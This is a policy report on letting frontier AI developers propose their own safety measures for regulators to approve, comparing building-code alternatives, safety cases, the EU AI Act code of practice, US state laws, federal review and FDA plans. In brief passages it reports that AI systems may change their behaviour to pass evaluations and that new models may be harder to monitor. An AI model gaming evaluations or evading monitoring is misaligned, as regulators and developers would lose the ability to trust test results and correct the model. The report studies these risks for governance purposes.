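# Letting AI developers propose their own safety measures for regulators to approve

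## How proposal-and-approval regulation works

Under a proposal-and-approval regime, a firm proposes its own safety measures and may rely on them only if a regulator accepts them. American building departments work this way when a builder wants to use a material that the building code does not prescribe, and so do Canadian food inspectors when they approve a fish processor's hygiene plan. Some researchers want to extend the approach to frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. This might spread good safety practice faster, but it might also give the industry control over its regulator.

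In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that many AI safety practices are still immature, that developers are best placed to improve them, and that regulators lack expertise and access to information. They think a regulator can more easily judge whether a company's practices are adequate than write detailed rules. They also assume that developers' incentives diverge from the public interest, so they want close oversight from the start and more specific rules over time.

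A rule-writer who knows too little can easily pick the wrong measure. *Leashes, not guardrails* (Coglianese and Crum, 2025) gives the example of a ban on racial variables in AI systems. A model can still learn to discriminate by using zip codes, which correlate with race, and the ban may stop the developer from finding and fixing the problem.

Yet the same gap in knowledge also raises worries about industry control. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, presents approval as a remedy for the gap, since a developer that needs permission has to show its evidence. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the gap, along with rapid innovation and concentrated resources, among the conditions that favour industry influence, because policymakers who recognise their own ignorance seek expertise from dominant companies, which have a stake in the answer. Both points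 can be true, because an approval process informs the regulator but much of the information comes from the applicant.

### Three ways to write a safety rule

A regulator that wants to keep a corridor fire from reaching the stairs can write the rule in at least three ways. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) distinguishes them by the stage of a firm's work at which the rule intervenes.

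A prescriptive rule specifies the measure to be taken. For example, it might require the door to the stairs to be steel, a certain number of millimetres thick, and fitted with a spring that closes it. An inspector can check this in a minute. But manufacturers have little reason to develop a better door in another material, because they could not sell it.

Performance-based regulation sets the result and leaves the means to the firm. For example, a rule might require a door to hold back a fire for one hour in a furnace test, whatever its material. *Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004) compares a loose rule, that vegetation beside a railway must not become a fire hazard, with a tight one, that it must stay at least three feet from the track. The loose rule leaves more to the judgement of both firm and inspector. Both kinds depend on someone being able to check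 the result, which is simple for a door in a furnace and much harder for a nuclear meltdown. For rare catastrophes, the regulator has to rely on predictions, often from a model.

Management-based regulation requires a firm to analyse its risks, plan for them and follow the plan. For fire safety, for example, a building's owner must work out how fire could spread, write down how to contain it, and do what the plan says. The plan will probably include fire doors, and it may also include having a caretaker check that nobody has wedged them open, which a rule requiring only the doors would not cover.

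Coglianese and Lazer argue that prescriptive rules suit industries whose firms are alike and whose technology is stable, and that performance rules suit problems where government can measure results cheaply. Management-based regulation is best justified where neither condition holds. Coglianese and Crum think this is generally the case for AI, because its uses are so varied and the systems change so quickly. They allow for exceptions, such as a car's AI-assisted brakes, which regulators can test the same way as any other brakes.

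A firm left to plan for itself may write the plan that costs it least, so the regulator must be able to judge both the plan and the firm's conduct afterwards. Some laws require firms only to plan. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, Massachusetts required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan how to reduce them and to have a state-authorised planner certify the plan, but did not require them to carry it out.

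### Who writes the measure and who judges it

Regimes that let firms choose their own safety measures differ in who decides whether those measures are good enough.

| Form | Who writes the measure | Who judges it | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative compliance | The regulator writes a default rule; a firm may propose a substitute | The regulator, before the firm relies on it | The protection that the default rule gives |
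| Plan approval | Each firm, with no default measure to fall back on | The regulator, before the firm relies on it | General criteria for an adequate plan |
| Framework disclosure | Each firm, which publishes its plan | No regulator has to approve it; outsiders may criticise it | Whatever standard the critics bring |

Only alternative compliance and plan approval are proposal-and-approval regimes. Under alternative compliance, a door manufacturer that fails to win approval for a new material can still sell steel doors. Under plan approval, a refusal can stop the business altogether, so the firm has more reason to fight it and the regulator has more reason to hesitate before refusing.

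In fish processing, regimes with and without advance approval differed little in form. Canada and the United States both required processors to identify the points at which food could become unsafe and to set controls there. In Canada, the regulator had to approve the plan first. In the United States, inspectors reviewed it later, when they visited the plant. Coglianese and Lazer attribute the difference to the American agency's lack of resources to read every plan in advance. They see a better case for advance approval where the regulator cannot specify beforehand what a good plan contains, where firms might treat planning as paperwork, and where officials have expertise to share. Regulators must still inspect firms after approving their plans, so approval adds to their work. They can also require firms to file plans that do not need approval.

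A quickly growing number of frontier AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for assessing and reducing the risks of their AI systems. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) counted four such companies in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at twelve by December 2025. Publication lets outsiders compare the plans and may embarrass a company whose plan is thin, but it doesn't give anyone the power to reject a plan.

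### One approval, step by step

The clearest example of alternative compliance is a clause in the International Building Code, a model code that becomes law where a state or city adopts it. The clause covers "alternative materials, design and methods of construction and equipment". It was section 104.11 for many years and became section 104.2.3 in the 2024 edition.

The default rule is whatever the code prescribes. The clause also allows other materials or methods if the building official, the local officer who enforces the code, has approved them. For example, if the code prescribes a steel door and a manufacturer has made a door from a new composite, the manufacturer or a builder who wants to use it applies to the official, in writing if the official requires it.

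The applicant then provides evidence at their own expense. Thomas sets out the current requirements in *2024 IBC Update*, a set of training slides for building officials. Tests must be large enough in scale to predict how the product will perform in use, and whoever runs them must be acceptable to the official. The official may also require a peer review, which a draft of the new clause in the International Code Council's *BCAC PC Report* (2022) describes as an independent technical review by an approved third party.

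Few town officials could assess a new composite material alone, so an industry of evaluators has developed to help them. STRUCTURE magazine's *Evaluation of Innovative Building Products* describes the best known, ICC Evaluation Service. Its engineers choose the criteria a product must meet. If none exist for that kind of product, they draft some with the applicant, and a committee of building officials considers the draft at a public hearing. An accredited laboratory tests the product, the service publishes a report, and inspectors return to the factory periodically while the report is valid. Thomas (2017), in *Assessment of Alternate Materials and Methods of Construction*, counted 337 sets of criteria. The set for wooden I-joists (floor beams with a thin web between two flanges) covers strength, the web material and the adhesives, and makes fire-resistance testing optional.

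Officials across the country accept these reports, but each must still approve the product's use in a particular building. The evaluator is a subsidiary of the International Code Council, which writes the code. The Council's 2022 draft would have required evaluators to open their criteria to public input and review. The adopted text, as Thomas reproduces it, requires only that the report identify the criteria and, where required, that the official receive them.

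The official then decides whether the door is satisfactory, meets the intent of the code, and is "not less than the equivalent of that prescribed in this code". This is the equivalence test, which a proposed measure passes if it protects at least as well as the default rule. The 2024 edition applies the test to quality, strength, effectiveness, durability, fire safety and other aspects of safety. The official has discretion in judging equivalence, but must approve a door they find equivalent.

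Thomas teaches officials to work out what a prescriptive rule is for, then ask whether the alternative does the same job. A steel door, for example, has to hold back fire and keep closing after years of slamming. But if the rule is inadequate, an equivalent alternative will be too. Thomas notes in the slides that prescriptive codes do not necessarily rest on current fire science; many of their numbers came from consensus and are simply assumed to represent an acceptable risk.

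The model clause requires an official to give written reasons for refusing approval, but not for granting it. A manufacturer who is refused therefore has something to contest, while a rival or a tenant who doubts an approval may have much less to go on. The version of the clause in the Code of Massachusetts Regulations does not mention written reasons, while the energy code in the Washington Administrative Code requires them for approvals as well as refusals.

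Finally, the official files the application and the decision. Under the 2024 text, the public can inspect the record of approvals, and officials must normally keep it for at least five years or for as long as the building stands. A city can require longer retention. For example, the City of Dallas' *Product Approvals* page requires inspectors to keep the details of each approval permanently.

### Safety cases

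The building official can compare the composite door with a steel one, but a regulator of frontier AI would often have no such default and would have to judge the developer's whole argument for safety. Other industries call this a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context. Safety cases spread in the energy, petrochemical and transport industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, when critics complained that design rules gave firms no reason to think about the safety of the whole system.

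Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four components, and sketch each of them for an AI model:

- The objective states how safe is safe enough. In their sketch, a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of an event that kills at least 1,000 people is unacceptable.
- The argument explains why the system meets the objective, for example because it is not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it tried.
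- The evidence includes test results and reports from outside experts who tried to make the model misbehave.
- The scope fixes the conditions, such as who has access to the model and how much its abilities may grow before the developer must write a new case.

The process treats a system as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. The developer writes the case for safety, a reviewer inside or outside the company examines it, and a board or a regulator decides. As models grow more capable, the developer can no longer argue that a model is unable to do harm, and must instead show that its safeguards hold or that the model will not use its abilities to do harm.

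A safety case also requires more of a developer than a safety framework does. In a framework, the developer may promise extra safeguards once a model passes some threshold of ability, but in a safety case it must explain why a model below that threshold is safe enough to release.

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe in them, and that critics think they can create false confidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that safety cases about AI alignment, which concern whether a system pursues the goals its developers intend, depart significantly from established practice in the industries the term comes from. A good record in aviation would therefore be weak evidence that safety cases work for AI.

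### What would count as success or capture

After its first approval, a measure can spread from the firm that first used it to others, which is called diffusion. It can also be codified, meaning that what was approved case by case is written into a general rule or standard. Thomas notes that shopping malls, an example of codification, counted as an alternative design until 1982.

The preface to the International Code Council's *2024 International Building Code* (2023) explains how codification works today. The Council revises its codes every three years, and anyone with an interest can take part. Committees make recommendations, and some of their members come from industry bodies such as the National Association of Home Builders. Public safety officials with no financial interest in the outcome cast the final votes. A practice can also spread without a change to the code, for example when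 officials in one city after another accept the same evaluation report.

Regulatory capture is the steering of regulation away from the public interest and towards the interests of the regulated industry. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a broad definition from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers any process by which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, every proposal-and-approval regime is captured from the start, because proposals are meant to influence the regulator's decision. *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, in The New Rambler Review, quotes a narrower definition from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss. It requires that regulation turn away from the public interest consistently or repeatedly, and "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Under this definition, it is not capture if an official merely misreads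 a furnace test and approves a bad fire door.

The narrower definition still needs some account of the public interest. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests looking to the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. Moss and Carpenter also treat capture as a matter of degree, rejecting the older view that powerful firms always capture their regulators and shut competitors out of their markets.

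A proposal-and-approval regime succeeds if it produces safer measures than firms would otherwise have used and other firms adopt them. Adoption alone is not enough, because firms can also adopt weak measures, and may do so faster if those measures are cheap. A captured regulator could approve measures that steadily lower the level of protection, or set approval terms that only established firms can meet.

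The same approval can both improve safety and shut out competitors. For example, the composite door might really be better than steel, and its manufacturer might hold the patent and persuade a code committee to make the door's performance the new minimum. Fewer people would then die in fires, and every rival without a licence would be out of the market.

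## What AI laws and commitments now let developers propose

As of December 2026, neither the European Union nor the United States requires a frontier AI developer to get its safety measures approved before it releases a model. Developers write most of those measures themselves, and the rules differ in whether the government checks them and whether the public can see them. The European Union comes closest to alternative compliance, because a developer that rejects the official code of practice has to show the regulator another adequate way of meeting the law. American states mostly require developers to publish their plans, while the federal government relies on voluntary testing and promises. Regulators do approve proposals in advance for some narrower uses of AI, such as medical software that its maker wants to keep updating.

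### The European code of practice and its alternative

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", a category that covers only the most advanced models. These companies must test each model, including by trying to make it misbehave; assess and reduce the risks it creates; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article does not name particular tests or safeguards.

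A company can show compliance in three ways. It can meet a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard that the European Commission has requested. The law then presumes that the company complies with the obligations the standard covers. Until such a standard exists, the company can follow an approved code of practice. If it does neither, it must "demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

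This resembles the building code's clause on alternatives, but a building official judges whether an alternative is equivalent, while the Commission judges whether it is adequate, a word that Article 55 does not define. A company could in principle do less than the code of practice on some point and still pass. Article 55 also sets no deadline for the Commission's assessment and does not make a model's release depend on it. A company can therefore release a model relying on its own alternative and defend that alternative later, so the European route falls just short of a proposal-and-approval regime.

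According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts drafted the current code, which was published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have since confirmed that companies can use it to show compliance. The Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways will get, so a company with a different idea is at a disadvantage before anyone has assessed whether the idea is better.

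The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) leaves much of the substance to the company. Each signatory writes a safety framework setting out how much risk it will accept and why, and which safeguards it will add as its models become more dangerous. It also estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk its models have reached so far. For example, a developer might set one level for models that can find flaws in software and a higher one for models that can break into a defended network unaided, and promise to restrict access to any model that reaches the higher level.

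Before releasing a model, the company identifies and analyses the model's systemic risks and decides whether they are acceptable under its own criteria. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.

The company must give its framework to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, but the code does not require the Office to approve it. The company must confirm the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days of doing so. A company that used all the time allowed would leave the Office about a week to read it before launch. The company must then reassess the framework at least once a year, or sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on its safeguards. Like the American rules for fish processing, this is management-based regulation without advance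 approval.

In recital (f) of the code's preamble, signatories agree that if a developer can demonstrate "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by a more efficient route than the code's, its innovation advances the state of the art and merits "consideration for wider adoption". Under recital (a), they accept that they will often have to adopt at least the state of the art. A developer that found a more efficient way to stop a model from helping with biological weapons, without blocking useful medical research, might therefore change what the AI Office expects of its competitors.

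But recital (f) names no one to judge whether the outcomes are equal and sets out no procedure for adopting the new method. If an American building official rejects a manufacturer's door, the manufacturer can demand written reasons, but the recital gives a developer nothing comparable if the AI Office ignores its proposal. Following the code is also not a complete defence, because the code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

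### Companies that did not sign, and what the AI Office has done

The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other adequate means that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Because xAI follows the same safety chapter as its rivals, its partial signature does not show whether the Commission would accept a different approach to safety.

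Meta would be a better test, because it did not sign the code at all. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Act still applies to Meta, so if it puts a model with systemic risk on the European market, it has to show that its own way of meeting the safety duties is adequate.

The AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* draws on the experience of a firm that represents AI providers in Europe and had found the Office very cooperative until then.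 In Mätzler's reading, the Office now expects providers to have signed the code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". Providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55.

If Mätzler's wording reflects the Office's own view, a company that doesn't sign the code would still have to match it chapter by chapter, although Article 55 requires only that its alternative be adequate. The European test would then be closer to the equivalence test in the building code.

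The Commission has since pressed OpenAI and Anthropic, both signatories, about safety incidents involving their models. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission wants to know how many incidents happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies changed their practices in response. It has also asked for information about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Neither Mätzler nor Uuk reports any decision to accept or reject a non-signatory's alternative, so it is still unclear how strict the test of adequacy will be.

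Other developers might learn little even from a Commission decision, because Article 55 subjects the information companies submit, including trade secrets, to confidentiality rules. A competitor of Meta might never know which safeguards the Commission had found adequate, whereas an American builder can look up which doors the local official has approved.

Some critics doubt that the Office can check what it receives. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, notes criticism in October of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. In November, three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell, wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims such as evaluation results and the amount of computing power a company has used. Martino Lena worries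 more basically that providers decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose that these are choices. A regulator could therefore verify every number in a framework without examining the most important judgement behind it.

### State laws that require publication

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. Two other states have passed similar framework disclosure laws, New York with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315.

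Under SB 53, California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation, which includes a developer's failure to follow its own framework. A developer whose framework covers the required topics can therefore face more legal risk for breaking an ambitious promise than for making a weak one, which gives it a reason to keep its promises modest.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents the law as a way to gather evidence while AI is changing too fast for detailed rules. Because companies hold much of the expertise, the law relies on them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and it empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The paper concludes that California still needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents.

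Legislators have disagreed most about outside audits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares nine state, international and company frameworks, describes how New York and California each dropped a requirement for outside evaluation. New York's first version of RAISE contained one, but legislators removed it after fierce opposition. California legislators added one to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. Both laws now require a developer only to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator. Illinois requires outside audits, so a developer there cannot be the only judge of its own compliance, but the state still does not approve the developer's plan.

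The state laws are also narrower than the European rules. They concern catastrophes, which the American bills define by thresholds such as more than 50 or 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The European rules also cover harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. Both systems require developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. The deadline is 72 hours in New York and depends on the incident's severity in California.

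CSIS finds that the bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains that requirement. When legislatures required developers to publish safety frameworks, they wrote into law a voluntary practice that no official had first approved.

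### Federal review before release

In the spring of 2026 the White House considered going further, with an order that would have come close to requiring a safety case. Anthropic had restricted the release of its Mythos model in April, after reports that it could find thousands of vulnerabilities in major operating systems on its own. CSIS recounts that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, then spoke of a possible order under which companies would release such models only after "they've been proven safe".

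Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, created a voluntary process. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask the government whether a model will qualify while it is still under development.

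If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose those partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get a similar one.

Officials measure what the model can do in this process, which does not require the developer to propose safety measures or the government to approve any. The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance, so officials cannot veto a release under it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that dangerous models could escape review if major developers did not take part, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days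 were too short to find the risks.

Still, a developer might hesitate to refuse cooperation or ignore a bad result, because the government has other ways to intervene. On 12 June, ten days after the order, it used export controls to block non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how such measures affect companies' compliance with the voluntary scheme.

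The public knows little about the criteria. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final, but Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House did not disclose the document, the measures testers would use, or a starting date. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

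*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which more than 25 organisations from left and right asked the White House to publish an AI review framework. Officials had already previewed the framework with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. Large companies could then prepare for the review while small ones had to guess what it would involve, even though the same rules applied to both.

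The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration still declined to produce key documents.

Keeping these tests secret makes sense because a detailed test of hacking ability could help people build hacking tools. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) accepts a classified process but objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes, and that the government has no public criteria for choosing trusted partners. Classifying the qualifications of a company that wants early access is harder to justify than classifying the tests.

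The government also tests models under separate agreements between developers and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

### The White House commitments

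At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball describes the four-point plan in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies promised internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and enough authority for the staff who oversee them. They also agreed to independent audits and to have a board committee review progress.

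The administration announced no way of enforcing the commitments. Trump called them "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He also said the models were so complex that it was very hard for outsiders to get into them. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, described the commitments as a start. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes them as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but notes that other questions remain unanswered.

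The original document contained no dates, but the companies agreed on some in December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to set minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

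A company could meet every deadline in the White House timetable without anyone having found its models safe. It must hire an auditor by the end of December, but the audit itself has no deadline. The company's internal standards are due a month after the hiring deadline, and an auditor could confirm that the company followed them but never assess whether they are adequate. The timetable also has no equivalent of the public hearings on a building evaluator's criteria.

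The commitments cover Meta, which refused to sign the European code, and add outside auditors, which California and New York left optional. If the companies publish detailed roadmaps, competitors and critics can compare them.

### Where regulators do approve AI proposals

American medical device regulation lets AI developers propose plans for a regulator to approve. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally has to review a significant change to a device before the maker can sell the changed version. This is awkward for AI software, which its maker may want to retrain whenever new data arrive. Under a law that Congress passed in 2022, the maker can propose changes in advance in a predetermined change control plan.

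The FDA's guidance for AI devices divides the plan into three parts:

- A description of the changes that the maker intends to make.
- A protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that an update must achieve before release.
- An assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and of how the protocol deals with the risks.

For example, the maker of a program that looks for strokes in brain scans might propose to retrain it on images from new types of scanner. The protocol might require the new version to find at least as many strokes as the old one on a fixed set of test images, without raising more false alarms. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. After authorising both, it lets the maker release any update that stays within the plan and passes the tests, without a new application. A change outside the plan, such as using the program to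 look for tumours, would normally need a separate review.

The FDA thus approves a method for making changes, and many of the changes reach patients before the FDA sees them. This works only if the maker can say in advance what will change and how to measure whether the result is still safe. The maker of the stroke program can do that, because doctors can establish which patients in the test set had strokes. Frontier developers, however, often do not know what a new model will be able to do until they have trained it.

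Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 set up an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements with companies. A company hindered by a state rule applies to the office, explains the benefits of its product, and proposes how it will monitor and limit the risks. If the office agrees, the state relaxes its enforcement of the rule for a limited period, on conditions written into the agreement. The company can then try its product in the market while the state gathers evidence about whether it still needs the rule.

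In January 2026 Utah announced such an arrangement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. State rules ordinarily leave that decision to a licensed clinician. A patient who has already been taking a drug answers the system's questions about their health, and the system either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. The programme covers about 190 common drugs and excludes riskier ones, such as painkillers that can be abused and drugs for attention deficit disorder. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the system handles that class on its own.

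A general rule on prescribing would be unlikely to include a safeguard like the review of the first 250 cases, because such a review makes sense only for a system that will later make the same kind of decision thousands of times. But a mistake that harms one patient in a thousand would probably not show up in 250 cases, so the state has to keep monitoring the system after the doctors stop reviewing cases.

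The FDA and Utah can refuse a proposal before anyone relies on it, which no regulator of frontier models in the table below can do.

| Regime | Who writes the measures | Who judges them | By what test | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | The developer, following the code's outline | The developer before release; the AI Office can investigate | The code's requirements and the developer's own risk criteria | Often a redacted or summarised framework |
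| EU alternative means | The developer | The Commission, at no fixed time | Adequacy, which Article 55 leaves undefined | Little, because confidentiality rules protect submissions |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | The developer | No official approves them; Illinois requires an outside audit | Whether the developer meets the law's requirements for its framework | The framework, sometimes redacted |
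| Federal pre-release review | Nobody; the developer offers its model for testing | The NSA director judges the model's abilities | Classified tests of cyber capabilities | The executive order, but not the tests |
| White House commitments | Each company | An auditor that the company hires, and a committee of its board | Largely the company's own minimum standards | A roadmap; the timetable does not require publication of audits |
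| FDA change control plans | The device maker | The FDA, before the maker relies on the plan | Whether the device will remain safe and effective | Usually a summary of the decision |
| Utah's agreements | The company, in negotiation with the state | The state's AI office, before the trial begins | Whether the expected benefits justify the risks that remain | The state's announcements of agreements |

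## The argument that developers' proposals spread good safety practice

Researchers who want frontier AI developers to justify their own measures to a regulator hope for more than a way to stop dangerous releases. A good measure that one developer proposes could end up making every company's models safer. Put in full, the argument has six steps:

1. Developers know more than regulators about how to make their models safe.
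2. Fixed rules go out of date and encourage firms to tick boxes.
3. A developer that can propose its own measures has a reason to invent better ones.
4. When the regulator approves a measure, it certifies that the measure works.
5. Other developers copy it.
6. The regulator writes it into a rule for everyone.

The main texts are the paper on safety cases by Buhl and colleagues and *From Principles to Rules* by Schuett and colleagues, which have three authors in common. Neither sets out all six steps together. Both argue in some detail that developers know more than regulators, that rules become outdated and that freedom to choose measures encourages invention. They mostly assume that regulators will be able to certify the resulting measures, and say very little about why rivals would copy them. They propose turning approved measures into rules, but only in outline.

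Neither paper argues that regulators must approve models before release. Schuett and colleagues take no position on how to enforce their principles. Buhl and colleagues suggest that a regulator could begin by just collecting safety cases, and gain stronger powers if evidence emerged that future models pose serious risks. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) goes further by proposing that developers make a safety case for releasing a model before they start developing it. It predicts that such a scheme will "necessarily have the flexibility and agility that previous approval regimes lack". The scheme would let agencies write flexible rules, but agencies might still be slow to change them.

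### Why developers should choose the measures

Schuett and colleagues give reasons for their assumption that developers have superior knowledge. Developers employ many of the leading AI safety researchers, pay them much more than other research institutions do, and can give them unrestricted access to models. OpenAI, for example, developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Buhl and colleagues add that developers learn about a new model before anyone else, and that some of their knowledge is hard to pass on even when the law requires them to share it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that only the developer could take primary responsibility for some safety tasks, most of which need technical research and a share of the company's limited computing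 budget.

Outsiders have invented important measures too. Schuett and colleagues credit METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, with first developing the kind of safety framework that frontier companies now publish. METR did not need to train a frontier model to do that, but a new way of stopping a model from revealing how to make a pathogen would be much harder to develop without access to the model.

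The claim that fixed rules go out of date has stronger support. Schuett and colleagues describe the testing of frontier models as still more art than science, because a model's measured ability depends on the instructions, tools and extra training that testers give it. Suppose a rule required developers to ask each model a fixed set of hacking questions. A model that failed them would count as safe under the rule, even though it might succeed if someone gave it the right software and let it work for a day.

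*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI policy, also warns that requirements could become too rigid, and calls for a regulator that can adapt them. However, if regulators can update their own rules fast enough, this concern does not support letting developers propose measures.

Box-ticking is a problem even when the rules are new. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) makes this criticism of the EU AI Act's detailed oversight requirements. A regulator can verify that a company ran its tests and completed its documents without judging the quality of either. Whether compliance makes anyone safer depends on how well the regulator predicted which processes would prevent harm.

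Firms may also exploit a rule deliberately. Schuett and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which programmed diesel cars to pass emissions tests even though they exceeded the limits on the road. A safety case based on tests has a similar weakness because, as Buhl and colleagues warn, AI systems may change their behaviour to pass evaluations.

American nuclear regulation began with detailed rules and became less specific from the 1990s, after the rules had proved burdensome and had failed to prevent accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. Schuett and colleagues point out that early nuclear regulators knew more than the industry did, because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators, by contrast, start with less knowledge than the companies, which makes it even harder for them to write good rules.

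Some evidence from other fields suggests that firms' own plans can reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic pollution in American states with pollution-planning laws, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food companies had to plan for safety. These results concern planning in general, so they do not show that advance approval adds anything or that the best plans spread from one firm to another.

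### Why they might invent better ones

Comparing specific rules with safety cases, Buhl and colleagues write that under rules "developers lack incentives to develop safety practices beyond what is codified". If a rule requires a particular filter on a model's answers, a company gains little with the regulator by building a better one. But if the company has to show that its model is safe enough, a better filter strengthens its case. *Safety Cases Explained*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same argument about better evaluations. The preamble to the European code of practice also appeals to this incentive when it offers to consider more efficient methods for wider adoption.

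The incentive should be greatest for the most dangerous models. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous abilities, and that developers should not release such systems until they can. A company that solved this problem first could sell a model that its rivals had to withhold. It could also write a safety case with a broader scope and so offer the model to more people or for more uses.

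All this depends on the regulator being willing to refuse a weak case. If a well-written report is enough to win approval, developers will find it easier to write one than to invent a safeguard. Schuett and colleagues expect competition to push developers to spend too little on safety, but say they cannot tell whether this pressure favours principles or rules, because companies might abuse the freedom to interpret a principle but might also look for loopholes in a rule.

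Neither paper tests whether firms invent more when they can propose their own measures. OpenAI's training method does not show whether they do, because no regulator had offered to approve it. The method also made models more useful, so companies had a commercial reason to develop and adopt it anyway. A right to propose would make more difference for measures that improve safety without improving the product.

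### What a developer would have to show

Buhl and colleagues sketch a four-part safety case for an imaginary AI model, and they do not claim it would be good enough for a real one.

The model has a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and anyone with a free online account can use it. An AI assistant watches for misuse and alerts a staff member. The case covers a year of expected improvement from better prompting and tools, and some further training.

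The limit of one in ten million a year for an event that kills at least 1,000 people applies to each model separately. If a hundred models were each just under the limit, the chance that at least one caused such an event would be about one in 100,000 a year.

The developer divides its claim that the model is incapable of serious harm into smaller claims, each that the model stays below a "red line" for some dangerous ability. A reviewer has to check that the model stays below every line and that doing so would keep the risk under the limit. For a more capable model, the developer might argue that safeguards prevent harm, that the model behaves well, or that other AI systems have verified its safety.

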